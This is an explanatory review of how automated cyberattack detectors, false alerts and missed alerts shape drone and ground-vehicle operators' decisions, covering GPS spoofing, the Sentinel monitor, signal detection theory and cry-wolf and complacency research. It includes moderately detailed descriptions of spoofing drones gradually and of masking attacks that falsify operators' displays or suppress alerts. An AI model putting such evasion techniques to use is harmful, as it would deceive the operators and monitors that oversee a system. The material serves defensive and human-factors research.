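# How Automated Alerts and Missing Alerts Affect Operators' Responses to Cyberattacks

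## What must an operator do when a supervised system is attacked, and what can an alert tell them?

In supervisory control, automation runs a system while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. People supervise drones, aircraft, driverless ground vehicles and software agents this way. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. When nothing is wrong, operators spend most of their time monitoring. When a cyberattack occurs, usually without warning, they must switch to diagnosing and intervening, and they may never have seen an attack before. Some operators have an automated detector, which sends an alert when it detects a possible attack. Silence means that the detector is reporting nothing.

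An operator might be supervising four drones as they search a wide area for injured soldiers. Each drone flies itself through a list of coordinates called waypoints. The operator set the routes earlier and now mostly watches the drones' icons move along them on a map. Then an attacker on the ground starts sending counterfeit satellite signals to one of the drones. In this attack, called GPS spoofing, the drone's receiver locks on to the false signals and reports a false position.

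In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their group at the University of Texas used counterfeit navigation signals to mislead a ten-pound drone hovering over White Sands Missile Range. From about 620 metres away, their transmitter first matched the real signals to within a few metres, then raised its signals' power slightly above that of the real ones so that the receiver followed them instead. The team could then change the drone's reported position at will, and the autopilot steered the opposite way to compensate. In the last three trials, the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so it dropped towards the ground while a safety pilot stood by to take over.

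The operator's map may give no warning because it plots the position the receiver reports. Let *a* be the drone's actual position, *b* the false offset and *r* the reported position, so that *r* = *a* + *b*. The autopilot steers until *r* equals the planned position *p*, which leaves the drone at *a* = *p* − *b*. An offset of 300 metres to the south therefore puts the drone 300 metres north of its route, while the map still shows it on the route.

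This works only if the offset grows slowly enough for the autopilot to keep up. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2015), in *Security Engineering Project*, reproduced the effect with a real autopilot connected to a flight simulator, and the reported and actual tracks bent in opposite directions. They chose a gradual drift because an operator would respond immediately to a sudden jump in position, even if they thought the receiver was broken.

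The operator has to notice trouble on a map that looks nearly normal, perhaps by seeing that the camera shows the wrong hillside. They then have to decide whether the cause is an attack or a fault, or whether nothing is wrong, and choose a response while the other three drones keep flying.

### How an attack differs from a fault

An attacker, unlike a fault, can choose where and when a system fails. Horowitz and his colleagues built an attack that folded a drone's camera into the fuselage over a chosen area. In one version, this happened only when the operator ordered the camera to track a target. To the operator, this looks like a broken camera mount. Horowitz and colleagues point out that erratic camera movement may lead the operator to assume a malfunction and recall the drone. Recalling it would help an attacker who wanted the camera gone.

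A fault in the vehicle also tends not to affect the operator's screen, so the operator can see the problem on the instruments, but an attacker can corrupt the vehicle and the screen together. The same team designed an attack in which one hidden program changed the drone's flight plan while another, on the ground, sent false positions along the old route to the pilot's map. They also identified the reverse attack, in which a forged warning might persuade the operator to abandon a mission when nothing is wrong.

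Operators must also choose a response. Pilots train for engine failures and have checklists for them, but an attack may not match any checklist. Drawing on earlier work at the University of Virginia, Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* that operators without dedicated preparation neither respond in time nor dependably choose a good remedy. Such operators don't know the attacks, how well the recovery tools work, or how the adversary might react to a recovery in progress. The last problem doesn't arise with ordinary faults, because a fault doesn't adapt to the repair.

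A military pilot raised the same worry in tabletop trials at Creech Air Force Base. The pilot would have ended the mission even after the system had responded to the attack, because other parts of the attack might still follow. Barry Horowitz, who led the Virginia project, reports this in *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, an article for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. This is one pilot's remark, and the article gives no counts, but the reasoning is sound.

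An operator doesn't always need to know immediately whether a problem is an attack or a fault. If position data are bad, the operator needs another source of navigation whatever the cause. The cause matters for the next decision, which is how much to trust the remaining equipment.

### The Sentinel

The Virginia group's Sentinel is a separately secured monitor that checks a vehicle for illogical behaviour and alerts the operator. It compares pieces of data that should agree and treats certain disagreements as likely attacks, rather than searching for malicious code.

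In the Sentinel that Horowitz and colleagues built, one unit aboard the aircraft reads the autopilot's data and another on the ground records the pilot's inputs. If the flight plan changes without the pilot entering a change, the two records conflict. To check position, the Sentinel compares the autopilot's GPS reading with those of two extra receivers from other manufacturers, which cost about $100 each, and discards any reading too far from the others. It checks camera commands against rules based on the mission, since it makes no sense to retract the camera while tracking a target or to point it above the horizon.

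When a check fails, the Sentinel sends an alert. The designers directed it to a separate "cyber officer" instead of leaving the matter to the pilot because the pilot is already busy, the pilot might be the attacker, and an experienced officer might prefer to let the attack run for a while to learn what the attacker wants. The design also gave the alert its own secured radio channel, but the team used the autopilot's existing radio in the flight tests, so the flights did not test how well a separate channel would protect the alert.

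The Sentinel can respond automatically before anyone makes a decision, by blocking a suspect camera command or replacing a false position with one from a receiver that passed the vote. In Kim and colleagues' later design, which alerts the pilot directly, the automatic response also redraws the map with the updated trajectory. The pilot then chooses a fuller recovery: reload the original route, load another one, replace the navigation module, steer by hand, land, call in a fresh drone, or abort. For some options, the Sentinel displays a predicted recovery time in minutes and the share of functions expected to work afterwards, each with a margin of error.

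An attacker could also target the monitor, so the prototype ran on three small computers that voted on every detection and action. Its detection programs took only 300 to 500 lines of code each, according to AFCEA. *System Aware Cybersecurity* (2015), a summary of the project, proposes giving the monitor more protection than anyone could afford to give the whole vehicle.

An alert from such a device means only that two records disagree in a way that an attack would explain. Records can also agree during an attack. The spoofer in the running example would probably feed the same counterfeit signals to all three GPS receivers, which would then agree on the wrong position. Horowitz and colleagues focused on corrupted receivers and corrupted data inside the aircraft, and placed radio spoofing outside their project. They recommended adding inertial navigation, which works out position from motion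 sensors and needs no satellite signal.

### The flight tests of 2014

The Virginia and Georgia Tech engineers flew the Sentinel at Early County Airport in Blakely, Georgia, in the week of 6 October 2014. Horowitz's AFCEA article dates the flights to December, but the technical report, which includes the specific days, and a January 2015 University of Virginia press release both give October.

There were two flights and three kinds of attack. With the defence off, the attacks made the position stamped on the video drift from the true one, retracted the camera or swung it up towards the sky, and diverted the aircraft to another route. With the defence on, the Sentinel detected the false positions almost immediately, replaced them with good ones, and blocked the camera commands. It also flagged a waypoint change that no pilot had entered, and the operator then had the old route restored. When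 a pilot did change a waypoint, the Sentinel correctly labelled the change as normal. For safety, the false GPS data went only to the camera system and never steered the aircraft.

In one test, the team wanted to divert the aircraft while the pilot's map showed it on course, but the masking program froze the map instead. The backup operator corrected the route from a second ground station, which nobody had registered with the Sentinel, and the Sentinel raised an attack alert. Horowitz and colleagues call this a defining moment for the tests, since a hostile station trying to take over the aircraft would have produced the same data. That is a fair point about the detection mechanism, but for the people in the trailer it was in effect a false alert, because an authorised operator was rescuing the flight. A staged attack was under way elsewhere in the system, but the alert did not point to it.

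The flights showed that the Sentinel can catch attacks that its own builders wrote and launched on cue. They did not establish a rate of false alerts over weeks of routine flying. They also offer very little evidence about operators, because everyone present knew that attacks were coming and nobody measured how people responded. The case that matters most to an operator, a diversion hidden behind a normal-looking map, never worked in flight.

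### What an alert and its absence can mean

An attack is either under way or not, and the detector either sends an alert or does not. This gives four combinations, illustrated here with the example of the operator with four drones.

| | Alert | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | True alert: a drone is off its route and the operator has a reason to act | Missing alert: a drone is off its route and nothing prompts a check |
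| **No attack** | False alert: every drone is on its route, and the operator may recall one for nothing | Correct silence: the operator can get on with the search |

The operator sees whether there is an alert and has to guess whether there is an attack. How accurate that guess can be depends on how often the detector errs and how common attacks are. Kim and colleagues planned an experiment with twelve scenarios, three for each of the four combinations of alert or no alert and attack or no attack. The even split makes the combinations easy to compare, but it also means that half of all alerts are false and that half of the scenarios without an alert contain an attack. An operator in the field is unlikely to face attacks that often.

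The silent column needs more care than the table suggests, because three quite different situations can leave an operator under attack with no alert.

The drone may have no attack detector. The operator knows this, or should, and so has no reason to feel reassured when no alert comes. Any checking is left to the operator. The lack of an alert in this case does not count as a missing alert, because the drone has no device that should have sent one.

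The drone may also have a detector that fails to register the attack, as the three agreeing GPS receivers would. An operator who has learned that the detector usually works may check the camera picture less often than one who never had a detector, and so can be worse off when the detector misses an attack.

An attacker may also tamper with the evidence the operator relies on. One way is to suppress the alert by jamming its channel or corrupting the detector. AFCEA lists false and missed detections among the possible results of an attack on the Sentinel, and one pilot at Creech worried that such an attack could push him into counterproductive decisions. The attacker may instead leave the alert alone and keep the attack's effects off the display. An operator without a Sentinel would then see only a map that shows nothing wrong. An operator with a working Sentinel would also see an alert, and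 would have to decide whether to believe it or the map.

An experiment can produce "no alert" by removing the detector, making it miss the attack, or falsifying the screen. The participant faces a different problem in each case, so applying results from one to the others requires justification.

### Detection, speed and choice

Researchers can measure an operator's detection, speed and choice of response. Detection is whether the operator recognises that an attack is under way, regardless of whether the device does. Speed is how long the operator takes to recognise the attack or to act. The choice of response is the hardest of the three to score.

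A fast response can be wrong, so response time alone is not a good measure of an operator's performance. Suppose the operator with the spoofed drone gets a true alert and within two seconds presses "return to launch", a standard autopilot mode that sends the drone home. If the autopilot still relies on the spoofed GPS, the drone will miss home by the full offset *b*. An operator who spent twenty seconds switching to inertial navigation, which is less accurate but which the spoofer can't affect, would have done better. If the alert is false, the same quick recall takes a drone that isn't under attack away from a search for wounded people.

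Kim and colleagues treat the decision as a trade-off between the time a remedy takes, the quality of the system afterwards and the operator's confidence in the remedy. Testing a repair before relying on it takes minutes but settles doubts. Their list of responses also includes carrying on and ignoring the alert, which is correct when the alert is false and possibly disastrous when it is real. Researchers therefore have to decide before the first session which responses count as right in each scenario. The drones in this plan can fly for an hour at most, so the right response may depend on how much battery time is left. A careful repair that makes sense with forty minutes left could mean losing the aircraft if only five minutes remain.

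## Why do false alerts and missing alerts change behaviour differently?

Operators find out about false alerts and missing alerts in different ways. After a false alert, the operator can look at the camera picture and see that the drone is on course. A missing alert leaves the operator with nothing to check, so they may not learn of it until the drone is lost. The errors also affect different decisions, because false alerts give operators less reason to act on an alert, while missing alerts give them less reason to carry on when the detector is silent. We can calculate how much each error should change an operator's behaviour, but people in experiments depart from this in several ways.

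### How a detector trades one error for the other

Signal detection theory describes how a person or device decides whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy. Suppose a monitor compares a drone's GPS position with a second estimate from its motion sensors. On a normal flight, the gap between them is usually small, but sensor drift sometimes makes it large. When an attacker fakes the GPS signal, the gap is usually large, but a careful attacker can keep it small. Because the two ranges overlap, no cut-off separates attacks from normal flights perfectly.

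In the simplest version of the theory, the gap on normal occasions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During attacks it follows a curve of the same shape with a higher mean, *d′*. The detector sends an alert whenever the gap exceeds a cut-off, *k*. The hit rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal occasions that trigger one.

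The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(95%) = 1.64 and *z*(5%) = −1.64. In this model *z*(hit rate) = *d′* − *k*, and *z*(false-alarm rate) = −*k*. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off and leaves the detector's sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Averaging them and reversing the sign gives the criterion:

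*c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The measure *c* equals *k* − *d′*/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive *c* means the detector needs strong evidence before it sends an alert, and a negative *c* means weak evidence is enough. A detector with a *d′* of 0 does no better than guessing. Researchers apply the same two measures to people, including drone operators.

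A detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises false alerts on 5% of normal occasions has a *d′* of 3.29 and a *c* of 0. Catching 99% of attacks with the same sensors, and so the same *d′*, means lowering the cut-off until 17% of normal occasions produce a false alert. If the cut-off is instead raised so that only 1% of normal occasions produce a false alert, the detector misses 17% of attacks. Only better evidence, such as another independent sensor, can reduce both errors together. Designers usually accept more false alerts because a missed danger tends to do more harm.

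### What an alert is worth when attacks are rare

The hit rate is the chance of an alert when there is an attack. An operator who sees an alert needs to know how likely an attack is, which also depends on the base rate, the share of occasions with an attack.

At a base rate of 1%, 100 of every 10,000 occasions are attacks. The detector catches 95 of them and misses 5. It also raises 495 false alerts on the 9,900 normal occasions. Of the 590 alerts, 95 are true, so the chance of an attack given an alert, called the positive predictive value, is 16%. The detector stays silent on the other 9,410 occasions, 5 of which are attacks, so the chance of an attack during silence is about 0.05%.

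In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*:

P(attack, given an alert) = *bH* / [*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

P(attack, given silence) = *b*(1 − *H*) / [*b*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*)]

If half of all occasions are attacks, the same detector gives a 95% probability of an attack when it alerts and 5% when it is silent. Moving the detector's cut-off also changes the probability that an alert signals a real attack, as these figures for a 1% base rate show.

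| Cut-off | Attacks caught | False alerts on normal occasions | Chance of attack after an alert | Chance of attack during silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 17% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 16% | 0.05% |
| High | 83% | 1% | 46% | 0.17% |

Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, uses a similar calculation to explain why detectors that test well disappoint the people who work with them. In her example, an air cargo scanner catches 90% of explosives and gives false alarms on 5% of harmless items. If about one item in a hundred contains explosives, only 15% of its alarms are true. Operators therefore see mostly false alarms, even though the scanner does well on the two rates its developers look at.

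Over those 10,000 occasions, the 95% detector gives 99 false alerts for every attack it misses. Even an operator who eventually learned of every error would know the detector mainly for its false alerts.

Experiments can't easily reproduce the rarity of real attacks because they would need thousands of trials to include a handful of attacks, so researchers usually stage attacks far more often. The even split in Kim and colleagues' planned scenarios also makes *d′* zero, so the alerts give no information about whether an attack is happening, though participants wouldn't know this at the start.

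### When to act

A 16% chance of attack may or may not justify recalling a drone. Let *p* be the probability of attack, C_needless the cost of intervening when nothing is wrong, and C_missed the cost of failing to intervene in a real attack. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_needless, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × C_missed. Intervening is cheaper when *p* × C_missed is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_needless, which rearranges to:

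*p* > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

If a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the operator should recall when the chance of an attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. With a 1% base rate, they should act on every alert, even though five out of six are false, because a one-in-six chance is above that threshold. They should carry on when the detector is silent. An operator with no detector should also carry on, because 1% is below the threshold, so the alert changes what the operator should do.

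The operator should ignore the alerts only if a missed attack costs less than about five times as much as a needless recall. At a 50% base rate with the original costs, the operator should intervene even without an alert, because the chance of attack is then still 5%, which is above the threshold. In an experiment with those costs and that base rate, a participant who calculated the odds would have a reason to intervene every time.

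The rule assumes that the operator knows the possible losses, that intervening works, and that they must choose at once. Often they can check first. A check that settles the matter is worth making whenever it causes less loss than the expected loss of the best choice without it. In the running example, the best unchecked choice after an alert is to intervene, with an expected loss of 0.84. During silence it is to carry on, with an expected loss of about 0.03. If looking at the camera causes a tenth as much loss as a needless recall, it is worth doing after every alert, but not every time there is no alert. A slow check causes more loss than a glance because a real attack continues in the meantime.

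People don't generally follow such a rule. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use imperfect detectors, describes probability matching, in which someone who knows that 70% of alerts are true acts on roughly 70% of them. With the costs above and alerts that are 16% true, matching would cost about eight times as much as acting on every alert. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995) that Schuler recounts, just under a tenth of participants instead responded the same way every time, obeying an alarm that was 75% reliable and ignoring one that was 25% reliable. This all-or-nothing approach is consistent with the rule, as long as the person switches at the right point.

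### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, in papers from 2001 and 2004, distinguished two ways of depending on a detector. Compliance is acting on an alert, so an operator who recalls a drone at every alert complies fully. Reliance is neither acting nor checking while the detector is silent. An operator relies fully if they never look at the camera until an alert comes.

Whether operators should comply with an alert depends on the chance of attack after an alert, and whether they should rely on silence depends on the chance of attack during silence. False alerts greatly reduce the first chance but barely change the second. With the hit rate at 95%, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 17% increases the chance of attack during silence only from 0.053% to 0.061%. If people judged the two separately, false alerts would mainly reduce compliance and missing alerts would mainly reduce reliance.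 In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler later tested experimentally whether compliance and reliance are independent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), the technical report behind their 2007 journal article, tested the same prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to steady a drifting ball while watching a gauge. They had to work out the gauge's reading in their heads and press a key if it left a permitted range, which it did on half of the trials. Three groups had an aid that announced failures by saying "one" in a synthesised voice, and a fourth group had no aid.

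One group's aid made no errors over the 80 scored trials. A second group's aid gave 40 true alerts and 32 false ones but never missed a failure. The third group's aid missed 32 of 40 failures but never gave a false alert. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the response had been right.

With the false-alert aid, 56% of alerts were true and silence was always correct, so students had no reason to look at the gauge during silence. With the miss-prone aid, every alert was true, but silence was correct only 56% of the time. Dixon and colleagues measured how well the students steered the ball before any alert or failure, assuming that worse steering meant more attention to the gauge.

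| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alert aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' own *d′* for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Steering error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The report's text attaches 98 to the unaided group and 131 to the perfect aid. It also describes the aid as probably improving the steering, so the labels seem to have changed places, and the table puts them back.)

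Missing alerts had the effect that Meyer's distinction predicts. Students whose aid missed some failures watched the gauge themselves, so they steered worse than students with the perfect aid but caught 95% of the failures that their aid missed. When an alert did come, they responded as fast as students with the perfect aid.

False alerts did more damage than missing alerts. Students with the false-alert aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid. They still accepted 35% of the false alerts, and they detected failures less well than students with no aid at all. They also steered worse while the aid was silent, when they could safely have ignored the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alerts harm both compliance and reliance, while missing alerts harm only reliance.

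The finding about compliance is solid for such a small experiment, but the one about reliance is harder to interpret. On normal trials with no alert, students with the false-alert aid answered correctly 92% of the time, compared with 93% for those with the perfect aid, so the harm appeared only in their steering. They steered worse even than the unaided students, who had to watch the gauge all the time. If they had just stopped relying on the detector, they should have steered no worse than students without one, so something else was probably distracting them.

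Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The false-alert group heard 72 alerts and the miss-prone group heard 8, so the interruptions alone may have disturbed the steering. False alerts are also conspicuous and annoying, which may have led students to distrust the device both when it sounded and when it was silent. Or students may have looked at the gauge more often so that they were ready to judge the next alert. This third explanation would account for the extra looking without any loss of trust in the device's silence, but it fits poorly with the slow responses, because preparation should have made them faster.

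Eye tracking supports at least the claim that attention shifts. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, describes a drone simulation in which pilots flew with a system monitor that was either perfect or 60% reliable. According to a later account by Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alerts drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

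### How well the asymmetry holds up

Other experiments found different amounts of crossover. Dixon and Wickens (2006) had pilots fly ten simulated drone missions with ten system failures, adding either five false alerts or five misses, and found the two effects largely separate. Stephen Rice (2009) varied an aid's reliability between 55% and 100% and found crossover in both directions, with misses also reducing compliance a little.

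Schuler reports that student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe (2007) performed better with an aid that gave four false alerts for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of false alerts and misses. Pilots don't have to watch as closely for missed events when the aid misses few of them, and in that task this benefit seems to have outweighed the nuisance of the false alerts.

Gérard and Manzey (2010) found people more sensitive to missing alerts than to false ones. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, and Schuler reports that unchecked compliance fell by about 25% when the share of true alerts dropped from 90% to 70%. Unchecked reliance fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey attributed this to a wish to avoid errors of omission. A similar reason follows from the intervention rule. If a missed problem does much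 more harm than a needless response, an alert that is 70% likely to be true is still worth acting on, while a rise from 2% to 7% in the chance of a problem during silence could cross the threshold for intervening.

Schuler also pooled 22 studies, published between 1996 and 2021, in which people did one task by hand while a detector helped with another. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of alerts that were true, the share people followed without checking rose by about seven points. For every ten-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, the share they trusted without checking rose by about nine points. These two rates of increase did not differ significantly.

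People also checked less as the detector improved. The estimates suggest that they switch from checking to following the detector at about 70% accuracy for alerts and 60% for silence. These figures are rough because only three of the articles measured how often people checked alerts, and only two measured checking during silence.

The pooled data confirm that people adjust to a detector's accuracy, but they don't resolve whether crossover occurs. Schuler compared compliance with the accuracy of alerts, and reliance with the accuracy of silence. Testing whether false alerts also reduce reliance would require comparing reliance with the accuracy of alerts. The average slopes may also hide sudden changes in individuals, since a group's compliance can fall from 80% to 40% if half of its members stop responding altogether.

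Dixon and colleagues left open whether false alerts and missing alerts change behaviour differently because of how noticeable the errors are or because of how much people trust the system. The question was still unresolved in 2026, when Jackson, Sato and colleagues designed an experiment around it in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, using a simulated task of steering drones clear of collisions.

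### When a detector is worse than none

A bad detector can leave people worse off than having none, even though they can ignore it, because it takes up attention and sometimes persuades them of something false. In a 2007 synthesis, which Schuler summarises, Wickens and Dixon tried to find the point at which an aid does more harm than good. They used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people using an imperfect aid with people working unaided. Performance with the aid fell as its reliability fell, and matched unaided performance at a reliability of about 70%. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, and other factors, such as the difficulty of the task and the kind of error, account for the rest.

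In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, the kind of error mattered even though both faulty aids were right on 60% of trials. Students with the miss-prone aid detected failures about as well as students with no aid, while those with the false-alert aid did significantly worse.

The 70% figure is also a poor guide for cyberattack detectors, because it combines correct alerts with correct silences. When 1% of occasions are attacks, a device that never sends an alert is right 99% of the time but detects no attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks with 5% false alarms is right 95% of the time, even though 84% of its alerts are false. The synthesis describes laboratory tasks with frequent failures, so its figure should not be used as a minimum standard for a device that watches for rare ones.

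### The cry-wolf effect

Shlomo Breznitz named the cry-wolf effect in 1984. People who hear many false alarms respond slowly or not at all to later alarms, including true ones. The students who took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert showed a mild form of this effect.

Manzey and colleagues (2014) found a stronger form of this effect and conditions under which it nearly disappears. They ran four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, keeping the detector's *d′* at 1.09 and changing only how often faults occurred, so that the share of true alerts ranged from 10% to 90%. Schuler reports that when participants couldn't check the alerts, they left many unanswered if few were true, and most people came to obey or ignore nearly all of them. Far fewer ignored the alerts when they could check them, even if checking took extra effort. When a second task became more demanding, participants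 went back to ignoring alerts. Evidently, people ignore alerts they doubt only when they also can't check them or are too busy to try.

Accident reports suggest that the effect can contribute to deaths. Cazares cites newspaper accounts of a 1987 missile attack that killed 37 sailors on an American warship off Bahrain. Someone had turned off the audible alarm on the ship's threat detector because its beeping bothered him, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. Investigators of a fatal Amtrak collision in the same year found tape wrapped around a warning whistle in the cab. In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles airport switched off an audible alert after a false alarm, and two aircraft nearly collided two days later.

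Only the Los Angeles case connects the decision directly to a false alarm. In the other two, the recorded complaint was about the noise, so a quieter alarm might have been left on even if it had been wrong just as often. Switching an alarm off also goes further than low compliance, because a person who distrusts an alarm can still decide to respond when they hear it.

The best field evidence suggests otherwise. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 warnings that two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. They had often redirected an aircraft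 before the alert came.

A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and found that more false alerts were not associated with more actual losses of separation. The two papers describe almost the same number of alerts and come from largely the same team, so they provide little independent confirmation. With only five facilities, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

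Still, the result makes sense because controllers watch the aircraft on radar and can usually judge a conflict without the alert. When the conflict was difficult to visualise, they relied on the system more and complied with it less. A drone operator whose map shows a spoofed position has no independent view of the aircraft's location unless they check the camera or another sensor. The lack of a cry-wolf effect among controllers is therefore only weak evidence that drone operators won't show one, since the alert may be their only sign that the map is wrong.

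*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, a 2024 paper on West African airspace, argues that if false conflict alerts share a sound with other alarms, controllers might start to distrust and disregard those too. Its records contain 315 conflict alerts over eleven months, from a control system with more than eleven kinds of alarm. The mechanism is plausible, but the argument does not show that controllers disregarded other alarms.

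A recent paper on drivers, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, reports one experiment in which warnings were sometimes missing and another that added false alarms. When there were false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether overall reliability was high or low. This supports the cry-wolf effect but contradicts earlier studies that found better performance with more reliable warnings. The paper also cites a simulator study in which drivers who ignored an unreliable warning system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

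### Complacency

Missing alerts can reduce reliance only if the operator knows about them. In the gauge experiment, students knew that their aid would miss failures, and they saw on the screen after every trial whether they had been right. If a detector misses 5 attacks in 10,000 occasions, it is correctly silent thousands of times, and the operator may never hear about the attacks it missed. The operator then learns from experience to stop checking.

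Researchers call the harmful version of this "complacency". *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards it, gives three conditions for it: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than they should, and their performance fails as a result. The paper's review of earlier studies finds complacency in both experts and novices, and more of it with highly reliable systems. In one of those studies, people caught more automation failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review links complacency to divided attention, because it appears mainly when other tasks compete with the monitoring.

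The second condition matters because even an operator who checks as often as they should will miss some attacks, so a miss doesn't necessarily show complacency. In the earlier example, checking during silence is worthwhile only if the loss from checking is less than about 0.03 of the loss from a needless recall. An operator with three other drones to watch might reasonably check very rarely. To show complacency, a researcher has to say how much checking would have been right and then show that the operator did less. Many studies skip this step and treat a missed or late detection as complacency.

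Operators find it harder to decide how much to check a detector that can deteriorate without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data from 60 people whose aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. The extra errors were either false alarms or misses, and the analysis measures how soon people reported a change over 100 trials. The losses were small, but the task is closer to the operator's problem than one where people know the aid's faults in advance.

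An attacker can cause a much larger loss. Suppose attackers learn which methods the detector handles badly and switch to one that it catches only 20% of the time. If attacks still occur on 1% of occasions, the chance of attack during silence rises about sixteenfold, from 0.05% to 0.84%. That is still below the 2% threshold for intervening, but a check during silence is now worth making if it costs up to 0.42 times as much as a needless recall, up from 0.03. The operator gets no signal to check more. False alerts come as often as before, and total alerts fall from 590 to 515 per 10,000 occasions, which the operator could easily mistake for a quiet period.

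## What do operators do when an attack comes without an alert?

When a detector misses an attack, the operator can still catch it by noticing that something is wrong, such as a camera showing the wrong hillside or a truck making a turn nobody commanded. The operator then has to weigh what they see against the lack of an alert. The closest test of this, designed around a theory of suspicion, put 32 Air Force officers in charge of a ground vehicle with a Sentinel.

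### Suspicion theory

Philip Bobko and colleagues proposed the theory in 2014 for people who work with computers and automation. In their account, a person is suspicious when they are uncertain about what is going on, think someone may be acting with malicious intent, and are thinking harder than usual to find other explanations and more information, all at the same time. An operator whose camera picture disappears in heavy rain may be uncertain and work hard on the problem, but isn't suspicious if they never consider malice.

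Distrust is the expectation that a person or device will let you down. An operator who distrusts a detector has reached a conclusion and can act on it, for example by ignoring the detector, while a suspicious operator is still comparing explanations. Operators can distrust a device without suspecting sabotage, as with a camera mount that jams every week. A hacked vehicle can look like a failure of competence or a failure of integrity. *Integrity-Based Trust Violations within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, argues that research on trust in automation has dealt with the first kind of failure and should also study the second.

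The theory predicts a wider search for information because a possible attack gives the operator more explanations to rule out. When a truck drifts off its route, an operator who considers only faults can check the steering and navigation readings, but one who suspects an attack needs evidence from somewhere the attacker hasn't reached, because those readings may be false too. According to *System Aware Cybersecurity*, the pilots in the tabletop trials at Creech Air Force Base went further, asking how they would know that the Sentinel itself wasn't under attack and what an attack meant for aircraft still in the hangar being readied for later missions. They also wanted to know whether they could reach a cyber expert when something happened.

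The 2015 paper *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks* describes suspicion as the link between an operator's normal way of working and the changed behaviour needed to detect and react to an attack. On this view, an operator who never becomes suspicious carries on as usual. But a suspicious operator can spend too long investigating or reach the wrong conclusion, so the theory doesn't predict whether more suspicion will improve performance.

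### How much silence should count

An operator who sees something odd while the detector is silent shouldn't automatically ignore the detector. Silence is evidence too, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose that what the operator sees is *L* times as likely during an attack as on a normal occasion. With the detector's hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, the odds of an attack are:

odds after silence = odds at the base rate × *L* × (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*)

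The formula assumes that the detector's errors are independent of what the operator sees, both when there is an attack and when there isn't. For the detector in the earlier examples, which catches 95% of attacks and gives false alerts on 5% of normal occasions, the last term is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Without an alert, the operator's own evidence therefore has to be 19 times as strong as it would with no detector to justify the same conclusion.

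Suppose that attacks occur on 1% of occasions and that a truck makes a turn that is 200 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The chance of an attack is then about 67% without a detector and about 10% if this detector stays silent. The silence justifies a much lower estimate, but 10% is still well above the earlier 2% threshold for intervening, so an operator who carried on because no alert had come would be over-relying on the detector.

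A missing alert is much weaker evidence that there is no attack when the detector often misses that kind of attack. If it catches only 20% of such attacks, the last term becomes 0.8/0.95 and the chance of an attack is about 63%, nearly the same as with no detector. The operator doesn't know which kind of attack they might be facing, so they can't know how much weight to give the missing alert.

### The ground-vehicle experiment

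Christopher Gay, then a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, ran the experiment with Barry Horowitz, John Elshaw, Philip Bobko and Inki Kim at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Each participant worked with a remotely controlled truck and a Sentinel through scenarios that, according to *System Aware Cybersecurity*, ranged from a training mission in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East. Only some scenarios contained an attack, and the Sentinel sometimes missed one or gave a false alert. The team measured participants' workload and decision time, how uncertain and suspicious they felt, how much malicious intent they perceived, and how serious they thought the consequences were.

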